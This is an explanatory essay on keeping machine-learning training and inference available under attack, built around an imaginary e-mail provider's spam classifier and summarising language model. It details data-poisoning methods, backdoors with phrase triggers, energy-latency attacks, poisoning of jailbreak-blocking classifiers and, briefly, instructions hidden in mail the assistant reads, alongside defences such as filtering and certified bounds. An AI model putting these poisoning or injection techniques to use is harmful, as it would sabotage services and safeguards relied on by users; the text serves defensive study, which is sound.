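# Keeping machine-learning training and inference available under attack

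## What availability means for training and for a deployed model

Availability is one of the three classical goals of information security, along with confidentiality and integrity. A system is available when authorized users can access and use it on demand. Machine learning complicates this because a model must be trained on data before it can be used, and an attacker can interfere with either stage. The attacker may tamper with the training data so that the finished model is useless, or may drastically slow the model after it is deployed.

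### Training, weights, inference and tokens

An imaginary e-mail provider runs two models. One is a classifier that sorts incoming messages into spam and legitimate mail, and the company trains it in-house. The other is a language model that summarises messages and drafts replies for subscribers.

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, write it as h_θ(x), where x is the input (here, a message) and θ stands for the weights. Training is the search for good values of θ. The provider collects past messages, each labeled "spam" or "legitimate". A program compares the model's output with the label and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The program then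 moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size, and repeats the process with the next batch of messages. For large models, many machines, called workers, share this work. Each worker computes a gradient on its own slice of the data, and the program combines the gradients before it updates the weights.

When training ends, the company fixes the weights and runs the model on new messages, which is called inference. A simple classifier does about the same amount of work for every message, but a language model's work varies. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it produces one token at a time until it emits a signal that ends the output. A two-line message may lead to a two-line summary or to thousands of tokens. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and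 Defenses* that the model's output therefore determines how much computation a request takes. Anyone who can steer the output can increase that computation.

### Two definitions, and where they part

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish training-stage availability from inference-stage availability. A system has training-stage availability if its training still yields a "valid and usable model" when an adversary tries to spoil it. A model too inaccurate to use counts as a failure. Inference-stage availability means the system provides its service "on demand in a timely manner". Their examples are a self-driving car, whose models must decide in real time to keep it on the road, and a chatbot that should reply promptly. The e-mail provider could fail at the training stage even if its servers ran perfectly, because it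 could sort every message within milliseconds and still get half of them wrong.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an "availability breakdown" as deliberate interference that disrupts other users' "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. According to the taxonomy, an attack can occur during training or deployment, but people usually feel the effect at deployment.

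NIST's wording therefore counts a harm only if it affects a user. Suppose that someone corrupts the provider's training run. The engineers see that the new classifier is far below standard, discard it and start again, while last year's classifier stays in service and no subscriber notices anything. Qi and colleagues would call this a loss of training-stage availability, but it fits NIST's definition badly because nobody has lost access to a service. NIST's wording works better when a model passes its accuracy tests but runs slowly in service because its training data was tampered with. Gu and colleagues catalogue several attacks of this sort. Under the two-part definition, the cause lies in training and the failure in deployment, so an assessor who checks each stage separately could pass both.

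Neither definition explicitly covers a training run that succeeds at ruinous cost. If an attack doubles the length of training, the procedure has still produced a usable model and no user has lost a service. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of attacks on machine learning, does include attacks that increase energy use or computing time during training, raising its cost and delaying deployment. It seems right to count these as attacks on availability, because a model that arrives three months late was unavailable for those months.

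The other disagreement is over whether to include attacks on the platform that hosts the model. Vassilev and colleagues leave these to ordinary cybersecurity and cover only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. Qi and colleagues include request floods, in which an attacker sends so many dummy requests that normal users cannot get through. NIST's narrower scope keeps the subject manageable and leaves network defence to the people who already do it. But it doesn't matter to a subscriber waiting for a summary which kind of attack caused the delay, and an attacker can combine the two, as Qi and colleagues observe, by filling a flood with inputs that maximise energy use and delay.

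Dividing responsibility between teams also creates a practical danger. A classical flood works through volume, so network teams answer it with rate limits and filters. Gu and colleagues explain that a single well-formed request of ordinary size can require a lot of computation, and such a request passes those filters. If the machine-learning team leaves traffic to the network team, and the network team counts requests, neither team measures the computation each request uses. The wider definition of availability covers this case, but it excludes very little. It even includes a severed cable, which also stops a service from answering on demand but whose repair has nothing to do with machine learning.

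Papernot and colleagues argued in 2016 that availability is ill defined for a model in isolation and makes sense only for the whole system. This is hard to dispute at the inference stage, because a file of weights has no uptime or speed until it has hardware, a queue, a time limit and users. Gu and colleagues make the related point about measurement that the same increase in a model's work may be harmless or catastrophic, depending on the slack in the system, the limits already in force and what the system does with a late answer. For example, doubling the time per summary might do much more harm at nine on a Monday than at three in the morning.

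Someone who used only the index of NIST's attack codes as a checklist for a language model would miss energy-latency attacks, which are inputs that make a model use far more time or energy than normal. Page x of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which holds part of the index, lists these attacks under predictive systems only. Since June 2025, the taxonomy's official web page has also carried a notice of an error on page x.

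### Wrong answers, late answers and leaked ones

An attack on integrity makes the system produce wrong answers that the attacker has chosen. For example, a fraudster words a message so that the spam classifier labels it as legitimate, and it reaches the inbox. An attack on confidentiality, which NIST classifies as a "privacy compromise", extracts private information, such as the messages in the training set or the model's weights. An attack on availability prevents people from getting useful answers. Papernot and colleagues warn that integrity and availability attacks have closely related goals and often use the same methods.

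A deployed model is clearly unavailable when its answers arrive too late to use, even if they are correct. Gu and colleagues note that an attack that slows a model may leave its predictions unchanged, and is often designed to. For example, a summarization service under such an attack could return correct summaries after subscribers have given up waiting, and a monitor that checks only correctness would not raise an alarm.

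A model too inaccurate to use is harder to classify as a failure of integrity or of availability. Suppose someone tampers with enough training data that a new classifier sends a third of all legitimate mail to the spam folder. The wrong answers suggest a failure of integrity, but the attacker did not choose which messages would be misfiled, and the provider cannot use the model. Qi and colleagues treat this as a failure of availability, as do Vassilev and colleagues, who describe poisoning that degrades the whole model indiscriminately and so prevents its use. Papernot and colleagues discuss very similar tampering with labels as a matter of integrity. The name matters less than the remedy, which is to withhold the new model, keep the old one running and find the fault. To do that, the provider needs a threshold below which a model counts as broken, and neither of the two definitions of availability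 supplies one.

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, such as a certain phrase. If the phrase makes the classifier label a message legitimate, the attacker has obtained a chosen wrong answer, so NIST classes backdoor poisoning as an integrity violation. A backdoor can also affect availability. If the phrase makes the language model write gibberish, which Vassilev and colleagues mention as a possible result of poisoning, subscribers whose mail contains the phrase get no usable summary. For them the service is down, even though accuracy on ordinary mail and the uptime record both look excellent. Gu and colleagues describe a backdoor in an object detector where the trigger makes the computation take longer and accuracy on clean inputs is unchanged.

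These cases are best sorted by what happens when the trigger appears. If the model gives an answer the attacker chose, the attack is on integrity, while a useless or late answer makes it an attack on availability, limited to requests that carry the trigger. How much that limit reduces the harm depends on who controls the trigger, because an attacker who can put the phrase into a mass mailing can turn a tiny outage into a general one.

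### Why accident rates do not predict attacks

Engineers usually estimate a failure rate by counting failures. Suppose the provider's language model handles ten million messages a day, and one in a million contains an odd sequence of characters that makes the model run until it hits a time limit. Probably nobody investigates those ten failures a day. But an attacker who learns the sequence and puts it in ten thousand messages causes ten thousand failures. Qi and colleagues make the general point that a failure that happens by accident one time in a million may happen every time for an attacker who controls what triggers it.

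Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 otherwise, and let P(x) be the probability that x turns up in normal traffic. The accident rate is the average Σ P(x)f(x). An attacker chooses x, so what matters to him is the maximum of f(x) over the inputs he can send. One bad input makes that maximum 1, however small the average is. Test accuracy has the same weakness. Papernot and colleagues stress that it estimates only the expected loss on data like the test data, so a model could in principle score 100% and still be wrong on many inputs that practically never occur unless someone looks for them.

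During training too, an attacker who chooses which examples to corrupt can do more damage than random errors would, though sometimes only modestly more. A provider therefore can't judge the risk from how often human labellers make mistakes. Papernot and colleagues report experiments by Biggio and others on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, in two-class problems. An attacker who flipped labels at random had to flip about 40% of them to degrade the classifier, while one who started with the examples the model classified most confidently needed about 30% for a comparable drop. The theoretical limit in the worst case is much lower. Kearns and colleagues showed that if an adversary can modify a share β of the training examples, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε unless β ≤ ε/(1+ε). For a provider that wants 90% accuracy, ε = 0.1, so the guarantee fails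 once β exceeds about 9%.

Qi and colleagues conclude that security calls for worst-case modelling, in which the defender tries to minimise the greatest loss an adversary could inflict. That is persuasive, but the "every time" in the argument assumes an attacker who already controls the route, and gaining that control takes resources. Gu and colleagues recommend counting the cost of developing an attack, the cost of each attempt and the attempts that fail. Qi and colleagues also warn that an organisation preoccupied with determined adversaries may neglect cheap measures that such adversaries could bypass but that would prevent accidents. Historical rates remain the right tool for faults that nobody controls, such as a failing memory chip, but are of little use to the provider for anything a stranger can control.

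### What an attacker may control

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the capabilities they require. The table below regroups their list around the e-mail provider. It separates data from labels because an attacker can often submit examples without influencing their labels. NIST groups a worker's updates and the finished weights together as "model control", but the table separates them because different people guard each.

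| What the attacker controls | How it might look at the e-mail provider | Stage harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sends mail that the provider later collects for training | Training, if the model comes out unusable; inference, if it comes out slow or fails on a trigger |
| Labels | Marks spam as "not spam" from thousands of accounts | Training |
| A worker | Runs one machine in a shared training run and returns false gradients | Training |
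| Source code | Alters a library that the training program uses | Training; inference too, if the change plants a backdoor |
| Weights | Supplies a tampered ready-made model, or changes bits in the stored weights | Inference |
| Queries | Opens an account and sends very many requests, or unusually costly ones | Inference |
| Text the model reads | Writes a message containing instructions, which the assistant reads when it summarises the mail | Inference |

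The attacks in the table differ considerably in how long their harm lasts and how much access they require. The harm from a flood of queries ends once the attacker stops sending them and the backlog clears. Poisoned training data and altered weights persist, as Gu and colleagues point out, and affect later requests until someone finds and replaces the bad model. Anyone with an account can send queries, and anyone with an e-mail address can write text for the assistant to read, but changing the source code requires access inside the company or one of its suppliers.

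The rows are also not independent. If the provider retrains its classifier every week on recent mail, this week's incoming messages become next week's training data, so an outsider who can only send mail has some control over training. Papernot and colleagues say this kind of continuous learning often makes a system more exposed to poisoning.

### The measures

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right. To use it to decide whether to release a model, the company needs a holdout set of trusted examples that it keeps out of training, and a threshold that it sets beforehand. If the threshold is 98% and the classifier sorts 9,850 of 10,000 held-out messages correctly, it passes with 98.5%. A classifier that is excellent on spam but poor on legitimate mail may pass and still be useless to subscribers, so the provider should set a separate limit on legitimate messages lost.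 A language model has no single accuracy, so its developer needs a threshold for each task that matters.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines goodput, the productive share of training time, as the time spent on steps that the final run retained divided by the total elapsed time. The rest of the time goes on detecting failures, rescheduling the job, reconnecting the machines, loading a checkpoint (a saved state of the run) and repeating the work lost since that checkpoint. In a 21.9-day run on 6,144 graphics processors (GPUs), goodput was 77.0%, so about five days did not contribute to the final model. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports values of up to 97% for a similar ratio of productive time to elapsed time.

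It would be rash to rank the two on those figures, since the jobs, the machines and possibly the accounting differ. Both describe everyday failures and interruptions, so they are better read as the background against which an attack would have to show up. The measure also misses slowness. A run that crawls along without ever stopping or discarding a step has a goodput of 100%, so engineers need to watch its speed as well. (In the literature on serving, "goodput" means something else, the number of useful requests completed per unit of time.)

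Latency is the time from a request to its answer, and tail latency is the latency of the slowest few per cent of requests. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles (P50, P95 and P99). If 980 of 1,000 summaries take one second each and the other 20 take forty seconds, the average is 1.78 seconds and P50 and P95 are both one second. Only P99, at forty seconds, shows how slow the slowest requests are. When legitimate users share machines with an attacker, the latency that matters is that of the legitimate requests alone. Where a late answer is worthless, as in a car, the natural measure is the share of deadlines missed. Gu and colleagues prefer to state the rise in this share under attack as a difference rather than a ratio, because a well-built system misses almost no deadlines in normal conditions, which would make the ratio huge or undefined.

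Availability is the share of a period in which the service was working. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) gives the standard formula, uptime divided by the sum of uptime and downtime. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a 99% target allows a little over seven hours of downtime, 99.9% about 43 minutes, and 99.99% just over four minutes. Engineers call this allowance the error budget. A service with a 99.9% target that has been down for 21.6 minutes that month has used half of its budget.

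The figure depends heavily on what counts as "working". If the monitor only checks that the server accepts a connection, it will record perfect uptime for a language model that takes five minutes per summary or writes nonsense. To measure availability in Qi and colleagues' sense, a provider has to count a request as failed when its answer comes too late or is unusable. An attacker can also concentrate all 43 minutes of the month's downtime on Monday morning, whereas accidental outages are spread over the month more or less at random.

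## Screening labelled training data

Outsiders who can influence the spam classifier's training data may use that access to make the model worse on inputs in general. Researchers call this indiscriminate or availability poisoning. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) compares it to a denial-of-service attack.

An attacker who only wants his own messages to reach the inbox may need only a handful of well-chosen examples. To spoil the whole model, he has to change it much more, which typically takes access to more of the data, as *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out. The provider can make this harder by limiting how much of the data any one outsider supplies.

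### How three points can ruin a classifier

The crudest attack, flipping labels, works poorly against neural networks. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) doubled the size of a clean training set of handwritten digits by adding mislabelled images. The accuracy of two networks fell by 0.1 percentage points or less. Attackers do more damage if they also choose the examples.

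Suppose that each example is a single number and that training consists of computing the mean of each class. The first class has a mean of −1 and the second a mean of +1, with 100 points in each, and the classifier assigns a new point to the class with the nearer mean. An attacker adds three points at +100, labelled as the first class. The sum of that class's values rises from −100 to +200, so its mean moves to 200/103, or about +1.94. A typical first-class point, near −1, is now closer to the second class's mean, so the classifier mislabels it. If the points in each class lie close together, accuracy falls from 100% to about 50%, although the poison makes up only 1.5% of the data.

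Now suppose the provider rejects any value whose magnitude exceeds 3. The attacker's best option with three points is to put them all at +3, which moves the mean to −91/103, or about −0.88. The boundary between the classes shifts from 0 to 0.06, and hardly any points change sides. The filter limits how far each point can move the mean, so it works without identifying which points are malicious.

For a real model the attacker cannot find the best points by inspection, so he has to solve an optimisation problem with two levels. With θ for the weights, as before, it reads:

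max over D_p of L(D_v; θ*), where θ* = argmin_θ L(D_tr ∪ D_p; θ) and |D_p| = ε|D_tr|

D_tr is the clean training set and D_p is the poison. The attacker's budget ε is the size of the poison relative to the clean set, so ε = 3% means three poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones. L(D; θ) is the loss of a model with weights θ on a dataset D. At the inner level, the provider trains as usual, and "argmin" selects the weights θ* that minimise the loss on the clean and poisoned data together. At the outer level, the attacker looks for the D_p whose resulting weights perform worst on D_v, a validation set of ordinary examples that stands in for the mail the model will later receive.

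The levels are hard to solve together because each change to D_p in principle requires a new training run. Attackers therefore try to follow the gradient of L with respect to D_p. By the chain rule, this is the product of ∂L/∂θ*, which is easy to compute, and ∂θ*/∂D_p, which is hard to compute. The second factor describes how the finished weights would change if a poisoned example moved slightly, and much of the work on these attacks has sought ways to estimate it with less computation.

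### What the attacks achieved

Nelson and colleagues reported in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. The attacker sent junk mail full of everyday words. Recipients correctly marked it as spam, and the filter learned to treat everyday words as a sign of spam.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, tested how much a single training example could raise a classifier's error. They trained a support vector machine on 100 images to tell one handwritten digit from another, such as 7 from 1. They then gave an image the wrong label and altered it step by step to raise the error on 500 validation images. In the runs they present, adding this image to the training data raised the classifier's error from 2–5% to 15–20%. However, one image is a large share of such a small training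 set, and the attacker knew both the algorithm and the training data, an assumption the researchers defend as a worst case.

The derivative ∂θ*/∂D_p can be calculated exactly from the optimality conditions of a support vector machine, but neural networks have no such formula. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Wongrassamee and colleagues (2017) estimated it by tracing the training procedure backwards, which made it possible to poison neural networks and classifiers with more than two classes. Their attack was effective on 1,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When Lu and colleagues reran it on the full collection with 3% poison, a simple network lost 0.37 points of accuracy and a convolutional network, a type suited to images, lost 0.09. Computing the poison for the convolutional network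 took 2,153 hours, about three months. Lu and colleagues also found that two older attacks grew weaker as the training set grew, even with the poisoned share held at 3%. Results from tiny datasets therefore probably overstate the danger to a provider with millions of messages.

Their own attack used a second neural network to generate all the poisoned images together. At 3% poison, it lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST from 99.13% to 98.02%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it lowered the accuracy of a larger network, ResNet-18, from 94.95% to 89.41%. The poisoned images kept their correct labels, so checking the labels would not have exposed them.

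Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, approached the problem from the other end. They first altered a trained model's weights directly to get a bad model, and then searched for poison that would make ordinary training arrive at those weights. Training settles where the average gradient is zero, so the poison has to cancel the gradient of the clean data:

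g(clean; θ) + ε · g(poison; θ) = 0

With 3% poisoned data, this attack lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.7 points, compared with 5.5 for the same researchers' earlier attack. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, lost about 23 points on MNIST, compared with 2.8. Earlier work therefore found smaller losses for neural networks partly because its attacks were weak.

The cancelling equation also shows why the share of poison matters. In logistic regression, the loss function limits how far one example can push the gradient in the direction the attacker needs. The threshold for ε derived in the 2023 paper is about 3.6 times the inner product of the target weights with their gradient on the clean data. When that quantity is positive, no poison can produce the target weights with a smaller ε. For the damaging targets chosen for the neural networks, the estimated thresholds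 ranged from 0.98 to 2.48, which means roughly as much poison as clean data, or more. For networks this estimate is a good predictor but not a proven limit, and an attacker who falls short of the target weights can still do considerable harm, as the 13.7 points show. Least-squares regression has no threshold if the values are unbounded. The class mean in the small example is a least-squares estimate, which is why a few distant points could move it anywhere.

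All these attacks assume the attacker knows a good deal about the model. Keeping its design secret helps only sometimes. In the 2022 experiments, poison made for the simple network reduced logistic regression's performance by only 0.13 points, but poison made for the convolutional network reduced it by 3.22 points and the simple network's by 1.47.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, still uses the two-level formulation to define this family of attacks. More recent work has found new targets, including the classifiers that many chatbots use to block harmful requests. In a "rapid response" scheme, the company takes a few examples of a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards), generates many variants and retrains the classifier on them. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit the generation step to make the classifier reject harmless requests.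 If it rejects too many, the company either cannot deploy it or has to loosen its threshold, which lets more jailbreaks through. The attacker can also limit the false rejections to requests about one subject, such as molecular biology, or requests that name a competitor. The company is less likely to notice a narrower attack because the overall error rate barely changes.

### Limiting who can add data, and how much

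Provenance control means recording where each example came from and deciding in advance how much to accept from each source. Suppose the spam classifier trains on a million labelled messages and the provider uses at most 20 from any account. An attacker who wants to poison 3% of them, or 30,000 messages, needs 1,500 accounts. If the provider also ignores accounts less than six months old, the attacker has to set them up at least six months ahead.

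This takes almost no computation. It does discard data, and the loss is uneven because new subscribers may write in languages or receive kinds of spam that are rare among older accounts. Accuracy for new subscribers may fall even if the average holds up. Still, this seems the right place for a provider to start, because the damage depends so strongly on the attacker's share of the data. If an account later turns out to be malicious, the records also let the provider delete everything it contributed and retrain.

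Write access to the stored data needs separate protection. Most of the research assumes that the attacker can add examples but can't change existing ones without first compromising the system. An attacker who can alter the whole training set is far more dangerous, so this assumption is worth enforcing with access controls and with checksums that reveal any change.

### Rejecting data that lowers accuracy

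The provider can also test the effect of each new example before accepting it, as Nelson and colleagues proposed for their spam filter. It trains one model with the example and one without it, and rejects the example if including it lowers accuracy on trusted messages.

Testing each candidate point separately takes a lot of computation, because each one needs its own training run or a good approximation to one. It can also miss poisoned points that do their harm together. In the small example, one point at +100 moves the first class's mean from −1 to 0. The boundary moves to +0.5, and if the classes are tight, every clean point is still on the correct side. A provider that tests each of the three points separately against the clean data would accept all of them, and together they would ruin the classifier.

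Testing the data in batches, one for each source, partly solves both problems. With 500 sources, the provider needs about 500 training runs, which is feasible for a small spam classifier but not for a large language model. An attacker can still spread poisoned examples across sources. The method can also reduce accuracy on clean data, since honest examples of a new kind of spam may look unhelpful when the trusted messages are all old. If the provider bases hundreds of decisions on one trusted set, it needs another for the final holdout test.

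### Removing outliers, with a bound on the damage

The rule that rejects values beyond 3 is a simple form of data sanitisation, which means removing suspicious examples before training. Real examples have thousands of features, so Steinhardt and colleagues combined two rules. Their sphere rule discards an example that lies too far from the mean of its class in any direction. Their slab rule measures distance only along the line joining the two class means, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart.

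They then asked how much damage any attack could do to a model trained behind such a filter. Let F be the set of examples that the filter accepts and ℓ(x, y; θ) the loss on a single example x with label y. For any choice of weights θ, define

U(θ) = L(D_tr; θ) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(x, y; θ)

where L is the average loss on the clean data. However the attacker chooses his poison, no accepted example can contribute more than the worst one in F, so with weights θ the total loss on clean and poisoned data, per clean example, is at most U(θ). Training finds the weights with the lowest total loss, so the total for the trained model is at most U(θ) too. Losses are never negative, which means that the trained model's loss on the clean part alone also stays below U(θ). The defender searches for the θ that makes U(θ) smallest and has a bound that covers every attack within the budget, including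 those nobody has invented.

For a support vector machine that separates the digits 1 and 7, the certified bound on test error was 7% even with 30% poison. For one that separates photographs of dogs and fish, it was 10%. No tested attack produced an error above 4%. On IMDB movie reviews, however, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews had 89,527 word features, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive or negative, which gave the attacker many ways to create poison that passed the filter.

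The bound assumes that loss on new data is close to loss on the training data, and that the filter does not remove so many honest outliers that the model changes. It also assumes that the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, which is true for linear classifiers but not for neural networks. Computing the bound requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues offer it for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

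The least realistic assumption is that the filter knows the true class means. A provider normally has to estimate them from data that may contain poison. With up to 5% poison, both image datasets could still be certified, but with 30% the attacker shifted the means, and therefore the filter, enough to raise the error on the digits to 40%. The same thing can happen in the small example if the filter keeps points within 4 of the class's measured mean. With the true mean of −1, it would accept nothing above +3. But 30 poisoned points at +4.2 pull the measured mean to +0.2, which puts them exactly 4 away, so the filter accepts them. A provider can reduce this danger by computing the means from a small set of trusted messages.

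Distance filters don't take much compute, since they need little more than a pass or two over the data. However, they discard some legitimate examples, starting with the most unusual. The provider can measure how much accuracy this loses by training on trusted data with and without the filter.

### Attacks designed to pass the filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) built attacks against five filters: the sphere rule, the slab rule, and three others that remove examples far from their nearest neighbours, examples outside the main directions of variation, and examples with a high loss. Each filter discarded 5% of every class, and the attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training data. On the Enron collection of 4,137 e-mails, about 124 poisoned messages raised the spam classifier's error from 3% to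 24%. On the IMDB reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%. None of the older attacks they tried got past the filters.

A nearest-neighbour filter flags isolated points, so it can miss a tight cluster of poisoned examples. Koh and colleagues also proved that clustering need not weaken an attack on a two-class support vector machine. If the filter accepts a convex region (one without dents or holes), any weights that the attacker could produce with many different examples can also be produced with copies of just two, one in each class. Deleting exact duplicates does not prevent this, because the attacker can vary the copies slightly. The sphere and slab rules are less affected by clusters. To evade them, the attacker searches for the most harmful examples within the filter's limits.

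This does not refute the certified bounds. Koh and colleagues concentrated on the text datasets partly because the two image datasets already had certificates. How well a filter works depends on the data, and e-mail, with its thousands of word features, is vulnerable. A provider could compute the bound on a clean sample of its own mail. If the bound is high, the provider should not rely on an outlier filter alone.

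The attackers had large advantages, including knowledge of the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, but the attacks needed little computation. One took 27 seconds on two processor cores to find poison that raised the Enron error to 17%. The paper acknowledges a weakness that a provider can use. The poison consists of word counts, which may not correspond to any grammatical text, so a human reader might notice poisoned messages that the filters accept. If 124 of 4,261 messages are poisoned, a random sample of 100 will contain at least one poisoned message about 95% of the time.

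In the Enron experiments, stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) generally made results worse when the sphere rule was used to screen the data, even though it limits the influence of individual examples. This was apparently because the model could no longer fit both the clean and the poisoned examples.

### Trimming by loss or by gradient

Trimmed loss uses the model as the filter. The provider trains on everything, discards the examples with the highest loss and trains again, perhaps several times. This at least doubles the computation and also removes legitimate examples that are hard to learn.

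Trimming the examples with the highest loss can remove honest data and keep the poison. This happens in the small example if the loss is how much farther an example lies from its own class's mean than from the other's. After the attack, the poison at +100 is slightly closer to its own class's mean (+1.94) than to the other (+1), so the model classifies it correctly. The model misclassifies the honest points near −1, so trimming would remove those instead. Koh and colleagues exploited the same effect by choosing poison that would have a low loss under the bad model they wanted to produce. Lu and colleagues found that removing the 3% of examples with the highest loss reduced their attack's damage to the simple network only from 1.50 points to 1.49.

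Loss filtering still helps against an attacker who wrongly guesses the defender's training algorithm or loss function. In such cases, it substantially reduced the damage from all three of Koh and colleagues' attacks. Most attackers probably lack inside knowledge.

A more elaborate filter, Sever, finds the direction in which the examples' gradients vary most and removes the examples whose gradients have the largest components along it. This requires computing a gradient for every example and decomposing the resulting matrix. Lu and colleagues tested Sever on MNIST against their 2023 attack. It cut the convolutional network's drop in accuracy from 9.6 points to 5.6 with 3% poison, and from 20.1 points to 16.6 with 10% poison.

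The same experiments suggest that a much simpler range check works nearly as well. When attackers had to keep their poisoned images within the range of values found in the clean data, the damage at 3% poisoning fell from 9.6 points to 5.9 without any other defence, and to 4.4 with Sever added. A range check needs almost no computation and barely affects clean accuracy, so there is little reason to leave it out.

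### Voting among models trained on separate data

Partition voting, which Levine and Feizi invented and call Deep Partition Aggregation, limits the effect of poisoned examples that get through. The provider divides the training data into k separate parts, using a fixed rule based on each example's content, and trains one model on each part. All k models then vote on each new message. A poisoned example lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

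This gives a certificate for each prediction. Suppose 700 of 1,200 models vote "spam" and 500 vote "legitimate". Each switched vote reduces the lead of 200 by two, so 99 poisoned examples cannot change the outcome, wherever the attacker puts them. The guarantee holds whether or not the loss is convex and whatever the poison looks like. It covers only whether poisoning can change the answer, so a certified answer may still be wrong.

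Clean accuracy can drop sharply because each model sees so little data. With 1,200 parts, each model trained on a few dozen MNIST images. Lu and colleagues attacked such a system with 0.8% poison. The table shows each system's own clean accuracy minus the loss they report.

| Type of model | One model, clean data | One model, poisoned | 1,200 voting models, clean data | 1,200 voting models, poisoned |
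|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.4% | 84.1% | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| Simple neural network | 98.0% | 95.8% | 94.7% | 93.4% |
| Convolutional network | 99.1% | 96.4% | 95.5% | 93.9% |

Voting helped logistic regression, but both neural networks did better under attack without it. Voting would give the provider only partial protection against a worse attack than this one. At this level of poisoning, the certificate covered only about 47% of the test images for the convolutional network. With 3,000 parts it covered 50%, but clean accuracy fell to 93.2%.

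The certificate's limit is also an absolute number of poisoned examples. With 1,200 models, it can never cover more than 599 poisoned examples, because the lead cannot exceed 1,200 votes. In a training set of a million messages, that's 0.06%, far below the 3% in most of these experiments. A provider could raise the limit by splitting the data into more parts, but it would then have more models to run. Training them all takes about as much compute as training one model on all the data, since each example still goes to just one model. But each prediction requires running all 1,200 models, so protecting training this way would make the deployed service slower or much more expensive.

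### Data that owners make useless on purpose

Some people poison their own data because they do not want companies to train on it. A photographer, for example, can add faint noise to her pictures before publishing them. The pictures look the same to people, but a model trained on them learns little of use. Researchers call such pictures unlearnable examples.

Formally, this is nearly the same two-level problem. The inner level becomes θ* = argmin_θ L(D_p; θ), with no clean training data. D_p now holds every original image x_i with its correct label and a change σ_i, which is kept small enough to be hard to see. Controlling the entire set matters a great deal. Lu and colleagues observe that methods of this kind lower accuracy noticeably only when the poisoned share is large, sometimes larger than the clean share. A company that mixes the photographer's pictures with millions of clean ones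 will still get a working model, although her pictures may contribute little to it.

The noise gives the model a shortcut to learn. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (Huang et al., 2026) surveys several ways to produce it. Some methods calculate the noise with a stand-in model, including one that uses the objectives of adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a trained model). Others add simple artificial patterns that differ between classes, which requires no model. A network trained on these images learns to recognise the pattern instead of the object, so it can't rely on what it learned when it classifies ordinary photographs, which lack the pattern.

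Companies that want to use the pictures can counter the noise with adversarial training or preprocessing. Adversarial training alters each training image slightly in whatever way most increases the loss, so that the model cannot rely on faint patterns. Huang and colleagues report that this easily overcomes the earlier kinds of noise. It is slow, because each update needs several extra gradient computations, and it usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Preprocessing takes much less computation. Common ways of varying training images, such as blending two pictures or cutting out patches, have some effect. ISS, which compresses the images before training, works better than these and about as well as adversarial training.

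Researchers on the owners' side have responded by calculating the noise against an adversarially trained model. Many methods also assume training on labelled images and don't suit self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from the images alone. Timing favours the companies in any case, because they can save a photographer's pictures once she publishes them and wait for a better countermeasure. Lu and colleagues cite the criticism that unlearnable examples provide "a false sense of security", which seems fair for pictures that will stay online for years.

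The same technique threatens training-stage availability for a company that acquires a whole labelled dataset from one supplier, since the supplier or someone who tampered with the files could have altered every example. The typical sign is a model that fits its training data almost perfectly but does badly on trusted examples from elsewhere. Ordinary overfitting looks much the same, so a sensible next step is to retrain on compressed images and see whether accuracy on the trusted examples recovers.

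## Screening web text used to train language models

The checks on the spam classifier's data rely on labels, known accounts and a dataset small enough for people to sample usefully. The e-mail provider's other model, which summarises messages and drafts replies, got most of its ability from pretraining, in which a developer trains a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, the corpus. This text comes largely from the public web, has no labels and was written almost entirely by strangers.

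Pretraining corpora are too large for a person to read. By a common rule of thumb, Chinchilla-optimal training, a model needs about 20 tokens per weight, so one with 13 billion weights needs 260 billion tokens. Reading them full time at 250 words a minute would take about 6,500 years, and many corpora run to trillions of tokens. Random sampling is also unlikely to find a small number of poisoned documents unless the sample is very large. At an average of 1,000 tokens per document, the corpus holds 260 million documents. If 250 of them are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one or more, and a 95% chance would require a sample of about three million.

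### From web page to training document

Developers screen web text automatically. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps used to build Dolma 3, an open corpus. A crawler first downloads pages. Most of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores each page as the server sent it, without running the page's scripts. An extraction program then removes menus and other boilerplate, leaving plain text that often includes readers' comments.

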